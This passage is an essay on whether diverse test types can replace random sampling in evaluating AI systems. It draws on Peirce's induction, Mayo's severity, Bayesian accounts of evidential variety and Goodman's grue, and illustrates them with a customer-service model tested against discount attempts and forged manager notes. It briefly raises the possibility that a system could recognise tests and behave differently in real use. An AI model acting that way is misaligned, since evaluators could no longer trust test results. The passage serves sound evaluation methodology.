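# Whether diversity of test types can replace random sampling in evaluating learned systems

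## What does random sampling provide, and why do learned systems often lack it?

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Evaluators test such a system on some cases and then draw conclusions about others. Statisticians justify that step by choosing the test cases at random from all the cases of interest, a method that is well understood. For many learned systems, especially language models, nobody has a source from which to draw a random sample, so evaluators commonly vary the kinds of test instead. The question of how much variety can establish, and whether it can ever replace random sampling, comes from the philosophy of science, survey statistics and software testing as well as machine learning.

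Suppose a company is about to use a language model for its customer-service chat. Its staff have tested the model on 400 questions from the product manual, 300 complaints that employees made up, 200 refund requests, and 100 attempts to talk it into an unauthorised discount. The model failed 50 of these 1,000 tests. The company wants to know how the model will behave with customers.

The *target population* is all the cases about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion. For the company, this is every request that customers will send. A *sampling frame* is a list of those cases, or a mechanism for reaching them, from which the evaluator can draw each case with a known probability. A *random sample* is a set of cases drawn from a frame by chance, each with a known probability. The probabilities can differ. If the company draws complaints at twice the rate of other messages, it can count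 each complaint half as much afterwards. A *kind of test* is a group of test items that share a task, format, setting or method of construction. The company has four kinds of test but no random sample, because its staff chose the cases by judgement.

### What the draw buys

Suppose instead that the company has a complete list of the requests, a computer picks 1,000 of them at random, and the model fails on 50. The estimated failure rate is 5%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate) for success-or-failure outcomes as √(p(1 − p)/n). In this case, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 3.6% to 6.4%. If evaluators repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals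 would contain the true rate.

The hand-picked set gives the same interval, because the formula uses only the number of cases and the number of failures. But the interval means very little there, because random sampling is what justifies the formula. A random sample may contain far too many refund requests, and the interval already allows for that possibility. It does not allow for the possibility that a hand-picked set, however balanced it looks, leaves out whatever makes the model fail. With random sampling, the evaluator need not know what makes the model fail, because the selection does not depend on any feature of a case, including features nobody has thought of.

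The questions in published tests of language models are seldom chosen at random. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, calculates his intervals by openly assuming that a test's questions were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) and found that 17.1% had at least some items chosen at random from a defined range of tasks. Random choice was the only method used in 7.0%.

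Machine-learning researchers use the same reasoning when they hold some data back from training and measure the error on it. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what this assumes. The *empirical error* of a model f is its average error over the n test cases, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the correct answer and ℓ a measure of the gap between that answer and the model's. The *expected error* is the average of the same quantity over the whole distribution from which the cases come. Three conditions together are enough for the empirical error to estimate the expected error:

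1. The test data are independent of the model, so that nobody used them to fit it.
2. The test cases are independent draws from one and the same distribution.
3. There are enough cases for the average to settle near its expected value.

Weaker conditions sometimes suffice. A random sample from a finite population can replace the second condition, and some reuse of test data is tolerable if the error bounds are widened. The company can get enough cases if it has the budget. Independence from the model is hard to ensure when the training data may include much of the public web, though staff can write fresh questions. The second condition is the main problem, because the test cases have to come from the distribution that customers will produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the assumption of independent draws from one distribution "not directly testable", and their main example suggests that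 it can fail in ways that are hard to notice. Researchers recreated ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, by following the original collection procedure. Established models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, which the researchers attributed to subtle differences in how the two sets were assembled.

### Homogeneity

Chemists can find the melting point of a pure compound by testing one gram. They don't draw a random sample, because any other gram would give the same answer. The compound is a *homogeneous population*, meaning its members are alike in the property studied, so almost any sample represents it. By contrast, polling a thousand people from one town may give a badly misleading picture of a country.

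A formula that Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 makes the contrast exact. As *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) explains it, the error of a sample average has three factors, which multiply:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the property across the population, f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and ρ is the correlation between having the property and being in the sample. In a homogeneous population σ is zero, so the error is zero no matter how the chemist chose the gram. Random sampling doesn't change σ, but it keeps ρ close to zero.

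Without homogeneity or a random draw, even a tiny correlation produces a large error. For example, a model might fail on 5% of a million customer requests, and staff might pick 1,000 of the requests as test cases. Then σ is about 0.22 and the middle factor is about 32. If the staff lean very slightly towards easy cases, so that ρ is −0.005, the error is −3.4 percentage points. The measured failure rate is then 1.6%, with an interval of 0.8% to 2.4%, which excludes the true rate of 5%.

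Collecting more cases in the same non-random way narrows the confidence interval but does not correct the bias. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports that in one large poll for the 2024 US presidential election, the errors for Donald Trump tended to fall outside the textbook interval as the state samples grew, and exceeded ten standard deviations in the states with the most respondents. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) applies the point to image collections, and cites a non-random sample of 250,000 people that was only as informative as a random sample of 10.

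The evidence suggests that a learned system resembles the country more than the compound. Every copy of a language model is identical, but the company is sampling requests, and the model may not do equally well across them. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that small corruptions of an image cause sharp drops in the performance of image classifiers. Bean and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to minor changes in the wording of a prompt. They also describe a problem with reusing questions from AIME, an American mathematics examination that forbids calculators. The questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not have predicted performance on larger numbers, which language models still struggled with when the review appeared.

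Homogeneity is a matter of degree, and evaluators can measure it within a set of questions. For the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separated differences between questions from a model's inconsistency on the same question. The agency's announcement, NIST's *New Report*, describes two tasks on which the tested models averaged roughly 83%. One consisted of word problems about small tables and the other of arguments to judge as valid or invalid. Performance varied more from question to question on the tables than on the arguments. An evaluator who asks each question many times will therefore learn more from a handful of arguments about the remaining arguments than from a handful of table problems about the remaining tables. (How far the true success rate differs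 from one kind of test to another, the *between-kind variance*, is a separate quantity.)

A chemist who melts one gram of a pure compound can generalize to the rest because she has a theory of why one portion behaves like another. The melting test alone would not show that the compound is homogeneous. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model that handles one request should also handle a similar one.

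### Why the frame is missing

So the company needs a random draw, which requires a sampling frame. This was often feasible for older, narrower systems. According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, such systems had a bounded range of inputs and a fixed criterion of success, so a finding in one setting was informative about another. By contrast, a customer can type anything into a chat box. One can define a probability distribution over every possible text, but Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, object that defining one gives no reason to think future users will follow it.

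Uses also change after release. Developers may not anticipate every application, and new tools or instructions alter what a system can do, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes. If the company connects its model to the order database, customers will send requests that would have made no sense before.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that in social settings no true distribution generates the data. There are only finite populations, and somebody has to choose which people and which years to count. They trained models to predict incomes from US census data, once on the latest year and once on the latest four years, and around 10% of the better-tuned models' predictions shifted by at least 10%. Their own theorem shows that the usual guarantees hold, nearly unchanged, for random draws from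 a finite population. Even readers who reject their metaphysics can therefore accept the practical point that anyone who says a model "generalises" should say to which population.

Users also adapt to the system. Mukundan and colleagues say that later inputs depend on, among other things, the model's own replies, users' choices, the interface and the surrounding workflow. If the chat handles refunds well, more people will bring it refund requests. If someone discovers a phrase that extracts a discount, other users will learn it. The system therefore helps to produce its own target population, so a list that the company compiled before release describes a different population.

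Long interactions add another difficulty because they have no natural unit to count. A case might be a single reply, a conversation or a customer. Suppose the model fails in 5% of its replies and each conversation contains 20 replies. The share of conversations with at least one failure is 64% if failures are independent, 5% if they fill whole conversations, and 100% if every conversation has exactly one. The choice of unit also affects the confidence interval. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and when Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error was about three times as large.

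The company still has a frame for part of the population. Last month's messages to the human agents are a good frame for that month's messages. A random sample of 1,000 would support an interval for how the model handles requests like those, but extending the result to next year's customers needs a further argument. Mukundan and colleagues allow that a bounded workflow may permit a defensible distribution of inputs even where open conversation does not. Automated driving has a formal version of such a boundary, the Operational Design Domain, which specifies the places, weather, roads and traffic in which a vehicle is to operate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the domain as part of the claim, so any conclusion beyond it requires new evidence.

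Even when a partial sampling frame exists, privacy can prevent evaluators from publishing samples from it. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) plans a test of machine translation for two languages spoken in Namibia and can draw on traffic from a free WhatsApp assistant. Users' messages cannot be released for privacy reasons, so some test items are paraphrases. The paper concedes that these are not really usage data, only the closest publishable substitute.

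### Three aims

The missing frame matters a great deal if the company wants its tests to *estimate a failure rate*. Suppose that 30 of the 50 failures occurred among the 100 discount attempts, and the other 20 among the remaining 900 cases. Suppose too, generously, that the model does as well on real requests of each sort as it did on the tests. If 1% of customers try for a discount, the overall failure rate will be about 2.5%. If 20% try, it will be about 7.8%. The staff's figure of 5% reflects their decision to make 100 of the 1,000 test cases discount attempts.

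The staff did succeed at *finding failures*. They have 30 transcripts for the engineers, who don't need to know how often customers say such things. A search for failures should favour cases likely to cause trouble, but this makes it a poor way to estimate how often failures occur. Mukundan and colleagues discuss a study in which physicians put 222 medical questions from patients to four public chatbots and judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. They point out that the study shows these systems give harmful advice but doesn't estimate how often they do so in routine use. More generally, Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate of harm depends on the sampling, the scoring rule and the method of provoking the harm as well as on the model, so the rate can change even when the model does not.

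The company may instead want to *test a general claim*, for example that the model never grants an unauthorised discount. It can do this without knowing how common discount attempts are. The 30 failures refute the claim, and one would have been enough. If the model had resisted all 100 attempts, the company would still have had no failure rate for its customers, but the claim would have gained whatever support a general claim can gain from surviving 100 attempts to break it.

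## Can a theory be tested by a sample of its consequences?

The claim that the company's model never grants an unauthorised discount has more consequences than anyone could check. If it is true, the model will refuse a customer who asks politely, one who forges a note from the manager, one who asks in Welsh and one who keeps asking. Scientists have the same difficulty with any theory, so they derive some predictions from it and test those. The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) described this as a kind of sampling. He also worked on the statistics of ordinary samples, and he explained how a sample of predictions differs from a sample of objects.

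### Three kinds of induction

Peirce used "induction" to mean testing a hypothesis that someone has already proposed. He called the earlier step of coming up with the hypothesis "abduction" and regarded it as guessing. He divided induction into kinds only late in his career, in short papers that *A Note on Charles Peirce's Theory of Induction* dates to between 1901 and about 1905.

*Quantitative induction* estimates a proportion. Peirce's example in *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903) is a bag of berries. If about a tenth of the berries in a handful are female, we infer that about a tenth of those in the bag are female, and further handfuls will correct the ratio if it is slightly off. A company reasons the same way when it estimates its failure rate from 1,000 randomly drawn requests.

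*Crude induction* is the inference that something never happens because nobody has a well-established case of it. Until the end of the eighteenth century, scientists denied on these grounds that stones fall from the sky. Peirce gives this example in a draft of *A Neglected Argument* (1908), where he calls crude induction the weakest of arguments because a single case can refute it. He still thought people could not do without it, since they have no better information about most things.

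*Qualitative induction* tests a hypothesis by checking its predictions. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell noticed that the velocity of light had the same value as a certain electrical constant, and supposed that light was an electromagnetic oscillation. His hypothesis explained why magnetism rotates polarised light, which the older wave theory had not explained. It also led to the predictions that radio waves exist and that light exerts pressure, an effect that had played no part in suggesting the hypothesis.

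Peirce once tried to treat this last sort of argument as estimating a ratio too. He came to think this was a mistake, because a physicist who checks whether light exerts pressure is not estimating a proportion.

### Sampling the predictions

Peirce stated the idea most fully in 1901. In qualitative induction, he wrote, the investigator samples the possible predictions of a hypothesis, but these do not form a collection, because they are not units that anyone could count or measure, even roughly. One prediction may be more detailed than another. "The model refuses forged notes" could count as one prediction, as one for each manager whose name a customer could forge, or as one for each possible wording of the note. An investigator can often say that one prediction matters more than another, but seldom how much more.

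Peirce concluded that a set of tested predictions cannot strictly be called a random sample. He defined a random sample as one drawn by a method that, if repeated forever, would produce every possible sample of the same size equally often. Such a method exists only for finite collections. One cannot even pick a whole number at random in this sense, because it would be infinitely more likely to be above any number named beforehand than below it.

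Modern samplers can draw from an infinite list by giving cases unequal probabilities, such as 1/2 for the first item, 1/4 for the next, 1/8 for the one after that and so on. The lack of units is a more serious problem. A programmer who writes software to generate discount attempts gets countable items with known probabilities, but she has to decide where one prediction stops and the next begins, and how much weight to give each. The claim under test doesn't determine either, so her tests are a random sample of what the software can produce rather than of the claim's consequences.

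Peirce therefore relies on judgement. Sometimes, he says, the tested predictions appear to be "a very fair, or even a severe, sample" of the possible ones. In other cases, the investigator can say only that they are all the predictions she has been able to derive and test so far. He gives no rule for distinguishing these cases. He adds that a larger sample, or even further samples of a similar sort, may fail to correct an error in this kind of induction. For example, testing a system on another thousand politely worded requests for a discount would show little about how it responds to a forged note.

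In a manuscript of 1908, Peirce returned to the question of weight. He wrote that quantitative induction rests on "numerable instances of equal evidential values", so each berry counts for as much as the next. Qualitative induction rests on a stream of experience whose parts count for different amounts, and the investigator has to estimate how much each part counts from the impression it makes on her. But Peirce also attacked subjective probabilities. In *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis (Part I)* (Mayo, 2005), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo quotes his objection that they express only how well a new idea fits what we already believed. An impression of evidential weight seems open to the same objection.

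### What a run of successes allows one to conclude

In *Inductive Reasoning* (1903), Peirce imagines an experimenter whose theory passes twenty tests in a row, each designed to make success as surprising as possible. He says the experimenter will be confident of being on the right track, since 2 to the 20th power exceeds a million. He seems to reason that if each success had only an even chance without the theory, luck would produce all twenty less than once in a million tries.

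Peirce, however, rejects the mathematician Laplace's view that the theory now has a definite probability. He defines probability as how often a result follows when certain conditions hold. We can't count the universes in which gravity obeys an inverse-square law, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable the law is. The figure of one in a million is how often a worthless theory would pass the tests by luck, and it holds only if the results are independent. If the company's model refuses twenty requests because each contains the word "discount", the refusals have a common cause, and the twenty tests provide little more evidence than one.

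Peirce allowed the experimenter to conclude only that the theory very much resembles the truth, because he expected most hypotheses to need repair. His example is the kinetic theory of gases, which explains the behaviour of a gas by the motion of its molecules. Physicists began with minute spheres that occasionally collide. They later decided that the forces between molecules are mainly attractive, that molecules are systems with parts, and that the space in which they move freely is appreciably smaller than the volume of the gas. In such cases, according to Peirce, the discovery comes gradually, like daybreak. Investigators first meet facts that are unexpected but reconcilable with the theory, and more of these turn up until somebody has to modify it.

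### Do errors come to light gradually?

The kinetic theory illustrates what commentators call Peirce's *self-correcting thesis*, the view that scientists are entitled to use induction because, if they keep using it, they will correct any errors it leads them into. Mayo quotes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who wrote in 1978 that no part of Peirce's philosophy of science had drawn more severe criticism, even from sympathetic readers.

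The self-corrective thesis is plausible for proportions, since drawing more handfuls of berries will usually bring the estimate closer to the truth. It is much less obvious for theories, because refuting a theory doesn't supply a better one. In *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, Laudan (1981) judged that the idea had been trivialized over its history. As Mayo reports, he distinguished a strong version of the thesis from a weaker one, which requires only that scientists can tell whether a proposed replacement is closer to the truth than the refuted theory.

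Peirce's own argument, in *Inductive Reasoning*, concerns an endless series of crosses and circles. He says that one can discover their arrangement, whatever it is, to any degree of approximation by examining enough of them from the beginning. But suppose the series consists of a million crosses followed by nothing but circles. Someone who has examined the first 900,000 terms will have found a perfect regularity that doesn't hold for the whole series. She will discover her mistake if she continues, but she can't know how far she must go, so Peirce's guarantee is of little use to a company with a budget for 1,000 tests.

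Learned systems can fail in this way. The company's model might refuse every unauthorised discount until a conversation grows longer than the model can take in at once. The instruction then drops out of its input, and the model grants whatever the customer wants. The model would do equally well in tests with ten, twenty and fifty messages. The evaluators would have no early warning like the one physicists got about the kinetic theory from facts that were awkward but could be reconciled with it.

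According to Peirce, a mark of crude induction is that its errors come without warning. In an example he borrows, an ancient Greek who has never heard of tides watches the sea rise every half-day on the Bay of Biscay and concludes that it always will. There need be no sign beforehand of an exception, and it may happen on the one day he doesn't watch.

Another of Peirce's examples helps show when we can reasonably hope for gradual correction. Suppose somebody suggests that gravity acts in very short bursts. Physicists could look for irregular swings in faster and faster pendulums, up to perhaps fifty swings a second. If they found none and concluded that gravity acts without interruption, Peirce says, their argument would have the same logic as the Greek's. It would be stronger only because they have a separate reason to expect nothing new at still shorter intervals, which is that time is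 continuous.

So errors appear gradually where similar cases behave alike, and the investigator needs independent reason to believe that they do. Image classifiers' sensitivity to small corruptions gives us reason to doubt this of learned systems. Evaluators can at least check. Instead of scoring each attempt as a pass or a failure, the company could record how many rounds of pressure the model withstands before it gives way. If it gives way a little sooner each time the customer becomes more insistent, the tests may well give warning of worse failures. They will not give that warning if adding one phrase turns a model that always refuses into one that always agrees.

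Peirce's cautious wording doesn't help much when a model's behavior changes abruptly. A model that disobeys only when given one particular phrase does resemble a perfectly obedient one, since the two act alike in nearly every setting, but the resemblance matters little once customers have learned the phrase and can trigger the failure.

### Mayo's severity

In the second part of her paper, Mayo defends Peirce by reading "the long run" differently. She argues that he was asking how often a test of a given size would mislead if someone repeated it, rather than promising that an ever larger sample would close in on the truth. Suppose ten well-calibrated methods of weighing a person all show practically no gain. We believe the result because ten such methods are unlikely to have all missed a real gain, not because an eleventh weighing might bring the average closer to the true weight.

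She turns this into a requirement. A hypothesis H passes a *severe test* with data x if and only if:

1. x accords with H; and
2. the test would, with very high probability, have produced results less in accord with H if H were false.

Mayo reads quantitative and qualitative induction as differing in degree, according to whether the investigator can put a number on the second condition. In her example, researchers ran large trials that randomly assigned women to hormone replacement therapy or to a comparison group. Breast cancer was more common among the treated women, and the difference was significant at the 0.001 level, so she assigns a severity of 0.999 to the claim that the therapy raises the risk. Random assignment makes this calculation possible. For Maxwell's theory, physicists could say only that a test was strong or weak. In crude induction, the investigator has no particular reason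 to think that she would have found an error.

This improves on Peirce's impressions because two evaluators can argue about it. One can ask whether these tests would have revealed it if the model did give way to forged notes, and the other can point out that none of the 100 discount attempts contained a note.

Severity also depends on how the investigator chose the hypothesis. Peirce insisted that investigators decide what they are testing for before looking at the sample. In Mayo's illustration, researchers search twenty measures for one on which treated women did better, then test that measure on the same data at the 5% level. If the therapy affects none of the measures and the measures are independent, the chance of a spurious success is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The company would make the same mistake if it read its 1,000 transcripts, noticed that the model had never failed a customer who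 gave an order number, and then cited the same transcripts as a test of the claim that it never does.

Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by refuting theories, also wanted theories to face hard tests, and he called a theory that survives them "corroborated". But as Mayo explains, Popper took corroboration to be at most a report on past performance, and denied that it gave positive evidence that the theory was correct or reliable. If the model had resisted all 100 discount attempts, a follower of Popper would say that the claim had survived so far. Mayo would let the company conclude that the model is free of any flaw that those attempts would very probably have exposed. The company has to decide about next month, so it needs something like Mayo's conclusion. That conclusion also depends on the premise that a flaw serious enough to matter in use would have shown up in the tests.

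Investigators can sometimes check such premises. Mayo returns to the example of the scales, arguing that if they read correctly on standard weights, they should read correctly on unknown ones, unless the investigator's ignorance somehow affects the scales. That would take a malign demon, a possibility she follows Peirce in setting aside. The worry is less far-fetched for learned systems, because a system that can distinguish a test from real use could behave differently in each.

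Peirce also considered samples that are not quite random. He said that if some members of a population are twice as likely to enter the sample as others, the conclusion becomes less definite but need not lose all its force. Suppose the company's true failure rate is 5%. If the requests on which the model fails are twice as likely as the rest to be sampled, the measured rate will be about 9.5% on average, and if they are half as likely, about 2.6%. The estimate is off by a factor of nearly two, which may still be good enough for deciding whether to hire another supervisor.

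As a safeguard, Peirce then suggested making a second selection by a different method. It will probably go wrong in a different way, so if both selections give nearly the same ratio, both are probably near the truth. This is as close as he comes to letting variety make up for a doubtful random draw, and he warned against relying on it so much that one stops trying to sample properly. The check works only if the two selections have different errors. Complaints and refund requests written by the same staff may both be shorter and better spelled than anything customers send, and the failure rates on the two could then agree and both be wrong.

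### "Follows the instruction in all settings"

The company's claim about discounts is an example of the general claim that a system follows instruction X in all settings. Much of Peirce's account applies if evaluators treat this claim as a theory and test outcomes as its consequences. The claim implies more outcomes than anyone can check, and they have no natural units or weights. Evaluators should begin with the settings where the system seems least likely to obey, as Peirce advised on grounds of economy, because a single experiment can refute a valuable hypothesis but can hardly ever establish one.

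The analogy fails because "follows X in all settings" does not explain why the system follows X. Maxwell's hypothesis was about what light is, and physicists could derive from it effects quite unlike those that had suggested it. The claim about the system yields only predictions that it will follow X in other settings too. Peirce regarded predictions that merely extend the phenomena behind the hypothesis as a weaker kind of qualitative induction. If the evaluators also have no reason to think their tests would reveal an exception if one existed, they are relying on crude induction.

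A successful prediction is also less surprising here than Peirce wanted, since he looked for predictions that would very probably fail if the hypothesis were false. A model that fails in one setting out of fifty will pass most tests, so a pass does little to distinguish it from a model that never fails. By Mayo's standard, the claim that a model works in all settings will hardly ever pass a severe test, because a single rare exception makes the claim false and few tests would find that exception.

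Narrower claims are easier to test this way. The company might test whether the model treats a manager's note inside a customer's message as real authority. If a model with this flaw accepted half of all such notes, each independently, it would refuse twenty in a row less than once in a million times, which is Peirce's figure again. After twenty refusals, the company could be fairly confident that the model does not have this flaw, but it would have learned little about how the model responds to customers who ask forty times.

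Another difference is that a physicist expects the same result under the same conditions, whereas a language model can give different answers to the same question. One refusal therefore doesn't show that the model will refuse again in the same setting. The company may also replace the model next month, and would then have to repeat the tests.

The company can bring its claim closer to Maxwell's by adding a reason for the refusals. Its engineers might propose that the model refuses because it gives no authority to anything in a customer's message. This explanation has consequences beyond refusing discounts. The model should ignore a customer who tells it to change the address on somebody else's order, and it should grant a discount when the authorisation arrives through the staff system. A model that simply refuses whenever it sees the word "discount" would fail the second test.

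## Why would varied tests support a claim better than repeated ones?

The company may learn more about why its model refuses discounts from one request to change somebody else's address than from another hundred requests for a discount. Philosophers of science have long generalised from cases like this to the *variety-of-evidence thesis*. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, states that, other things being equal, more varied evidence for a hypothesis confirms it more strongly than less varied evidence. (To confirm a hypothesis here is to make it more probable, not to prove it.) Some philosophers have found exceptions to the thesis, although earlier ones quoted by Landes called it "undeniable" and a "truism".

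The economist John Maynard Keynes gave an early defence of varied tests in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Observations usually resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with the generalisation under test. If every customer who asked for a discount wrote in English, the refusals might depend on English, and a refusal in Welsh removes that doubt. Keynes called the differences between instances the *negative analogy*, and thought that new instances are valuable only because they may increase it. He still saw value in apparent repetitions, because we seldom know everything about our instances and a new one may differ in a way nobody noticed. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1944) called the argument very obscure and said he had never seen any force in it.

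Keynes's "only" seems too strong for language models, which can give different answers to the same question. By asking one question ten times, the company learns whether the model gets it right nearly always or about half the time, but it doesn't learn much about other questions.

In *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966), Carl Hempel gave a reason closer to Mayo's idea of severity. Varied tests put a hypothesis at greater risk because, if it is false, they are more likely to include a case where it fails.

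### Ruling out rivals

In 1982, Paul Horwich explained the value of varied tests by their ability to eliminate *rival hypotheses*, which are other explanations of the same results that predict different behaviour elsewhere. As a Bayesian, he represented degrees of belief as probabilities and revised them using Bayes's theorem. A Bayesian compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the results under one by their probability under the other. Multiplying the odds before the test by this *likelihood ratio* gives the odds after it. Peirce would have objected to the odds, but the ratio requires only that the results have a definite probability under each hypothesis.

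Suppose the company allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. In tests of kind A, the customer says how many days ago she bought the item. In tests of kind B, she gives the date, so the model has to work out the number of days. A competent model would pass any test of either kind with probability 0.95. A rival hypothesis is that the model uses a shortcut, comparing any number of days stated in the message with 30 and guessing if none is stated. Such a model would pass each test of kind A with probability 0.95 and each test of kind B with probability 0.5.

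If the model passes ten tests of kind A, the likelihood ratio is 0.95¹⁰/0.95¹⁰, which is 1, so the company has learned nothing about which hypothesis is true. If it passes five of each kind, the A tests still cancel, but each B test contributes a factor of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The ratio is then 1.9⁵, or about 25. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 96% confident that the model is competent rather than using the shortcut.

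These figures assume the model passes every test. A competent model has a 77% chance of passing all five B tests, compared with 3% for a model with the shortcut. One failure among the five would multiply the ratio by 0.05/0.5 instead of 1.9, leaving it at only 1.3.

Ten passes on B alone would have given a ratio of 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, so the most varied set of tests is not the best one against this rival. But the company has reason to divide its tests if it doesn't know which rival to worry about. Under another rival, the model might handle dates but not phrases such as "12 days ago", and so pass B tests with probability 0.95 and A tests with probability 0.5. Ten B tests could not expose that weakness, whereas five passes on each kind would give a ratio of about 25 against either rival.

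Suppose the model can handle both days and dates but gets confused when a customer asks about two purchases made at different times. Every test so far has involved a single purchase. The results are just as probable under this hypothesis as under competence, so the ratio is 1 for any mixture of A and B. If the company initially assigned a probability of one third each to competence, the day-counting shortcut and the two-purchase flaw, ten passes divided equally between A and B will raise its confidence in competence to 49%. No number of further single-purchase tests can raise it above 50%.

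The value of variety therefore depends on which rival explanations the tests can rule out. The company could add tests about warranties, late deliveries, gift cards and forty other subjects, but if each concerned a single purchase, it would still have no evidence against the two-purchase flaw. Adding one kind of test in which the customer has bought two things would check for that flaw, so the number of domains in a test set is a poor measure of its variety. An evaluator learns more by listing the ways the system might succeed without having the claimed ability, along with the tests that would expose each.

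### Spread is not the same as elimination

*Wayne, Horwich, and Evidential Diversity* (Fitelson, 1997) examines a formal version of Horwich's account, in which one body of evidence is more diverse than another if it is less probable under every rival hypothesis. Wayne had published a counterexample in *Bayesianism and Diverse Evidence* (1995). In it, an investigator is testing H₁, one of three hypotheses with prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

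| | Prior probability | Probability of diverse evidence | Probability of similar evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| H₂ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| H₃ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The diverse evidence is less probable under both rivals, so it meets the definition. But it lowers the probability of H₁ from 20% to 11%, while the similar evidence raises that probability slightly, to 21%.

Fitelson replies that the example is unfair to Horwich, because here the diverse evidence counts against H₁. Horwich was comparing two bodies of evidence that the hypothesis fits equally well. With that condition added, his claim becomes a theorem, and the reason is simple. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of H₁ after the evidence is

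P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁)P(H₁) / Σ P(E | Hᵢ)P(Hᵢ)

If P(E | H₁) is the same for both bodies of evidence and every other term in the sum is smaller for the diverse body, then the fraction is larger for the diverse body. The refund tests meet the first condition, since a competent model has a 60% chance of passing ten items, whatever their kinds.

The theorem defines diversity by what the evidence rules out, so it leaves open whether evidence that *looks* diverse will rule out more. Horwich's example was a graph in which the data lie on a straight line. Fewer parabolas pass close to all the points when they are far apart than when they are bunched together, so spreading out the data eliminates more rivals. Fitelson points out that this works because the hypothesis is simple. If the hypothesis is a complicated curve and its rival a straight line, widely spaced points could all fall where the curve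 crosses the line.

Landes (2020), in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, constructs cases of this sort for a large class of ways to measure spread. He places the narrower data where the hypotheses disagree and the broader data where they nearly agree. An evaluator could do the same by accident. Ten refund requests that differ only in the purchase date would look less varied than ten requests on ten subjects, but they are the better test if the suspected weakness is in working out dates.

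### Goodman's riddle

However many rival hypotheses the company rules out, others will fit every result so far. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known demonstration. Every emerald examined before a certain time t is green. Goodman invented the word *grue* for things that are green if first examined before t, and blue otherwise, so all these emeralds are grue as well as green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit them equally well, and the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is always 1 for emeralds examined before t. The hypotheses predict different colors for the first emerald examined after t.

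Goodman thought we are entitled to prefer "green" because of its *entrenchment*, meaning its long history of use in successful predictions. Other philosophers have put more weight on background theories about causes, which also do not come from the emeralds themselves.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the riddle to tests of AI systems. Suppose a model does well on a set of legal questions, each supplied with the texts needed to answer it. One could describe what it did as legal reasoning, as answering legal questions when given the texts, or as recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All of these fit the scores, but they lead to different expectations about how the model will do when it must find the current law itself. More questions written under the same rules may not distinguish between the three descriptions.

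Passing tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning does not establish that a model has a general ability either. Reynolds observes that its success may instead depend on something the tests have in common, such as a familiar format, overlap with the training data, short tasks or the absence of any interaction with users. The evaluator needs evidence for what he calls the rule of extension, the rule by which results on observed cases carry over to new ones, and testing more domains doesn't by itself provide it. He grants that correlations between scores in different domains are stronger evidence than the number of domains, though they too come from a particular set of models and tasks.

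The analogy with grue is imperfect because nobody can distinguish green from grue before t, whereas the company can test a customer with two purchases now. Reynolds recommends changing a condition that might matter while keeping the correct answer the same. In his example, a law firm is evaluating a system that searches for cases and drafts a memo. The evaluators insert legally irrelevant cases on similar topics near the top of the search results. A system that judges relevance should still write much the same memo, while one that relies on the order of the results should write a different one.

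Some rival hypotheses will always remain, and evaluators have to dismiss them for reasons other than test results. The company can probably ignore the possibility that its model fails only for customers named Gwendolen. Entrenchment, a phrase's record of use in past predictions, is less help with "can reason about law". People have long used that phrase to predict what other people will do, since a student who answers examination questions well can usually also look up a case. But that record concerns people, and the same abilities may not go together in a language model.

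### Sound studies that do not join up

The variety-of-evidence thesis applies to evidence about a single hypothesis. An evaluator who collects different kinds of study may end up with good evidence for several claims and none for the one that matters. Reynolds states the problem as a principle, where Warr(C) means that an inference C has enough support for its intended use and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making inference C₁ and then C₂:

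Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

So two inferences can each be well supported although the argument that runs through both is not.

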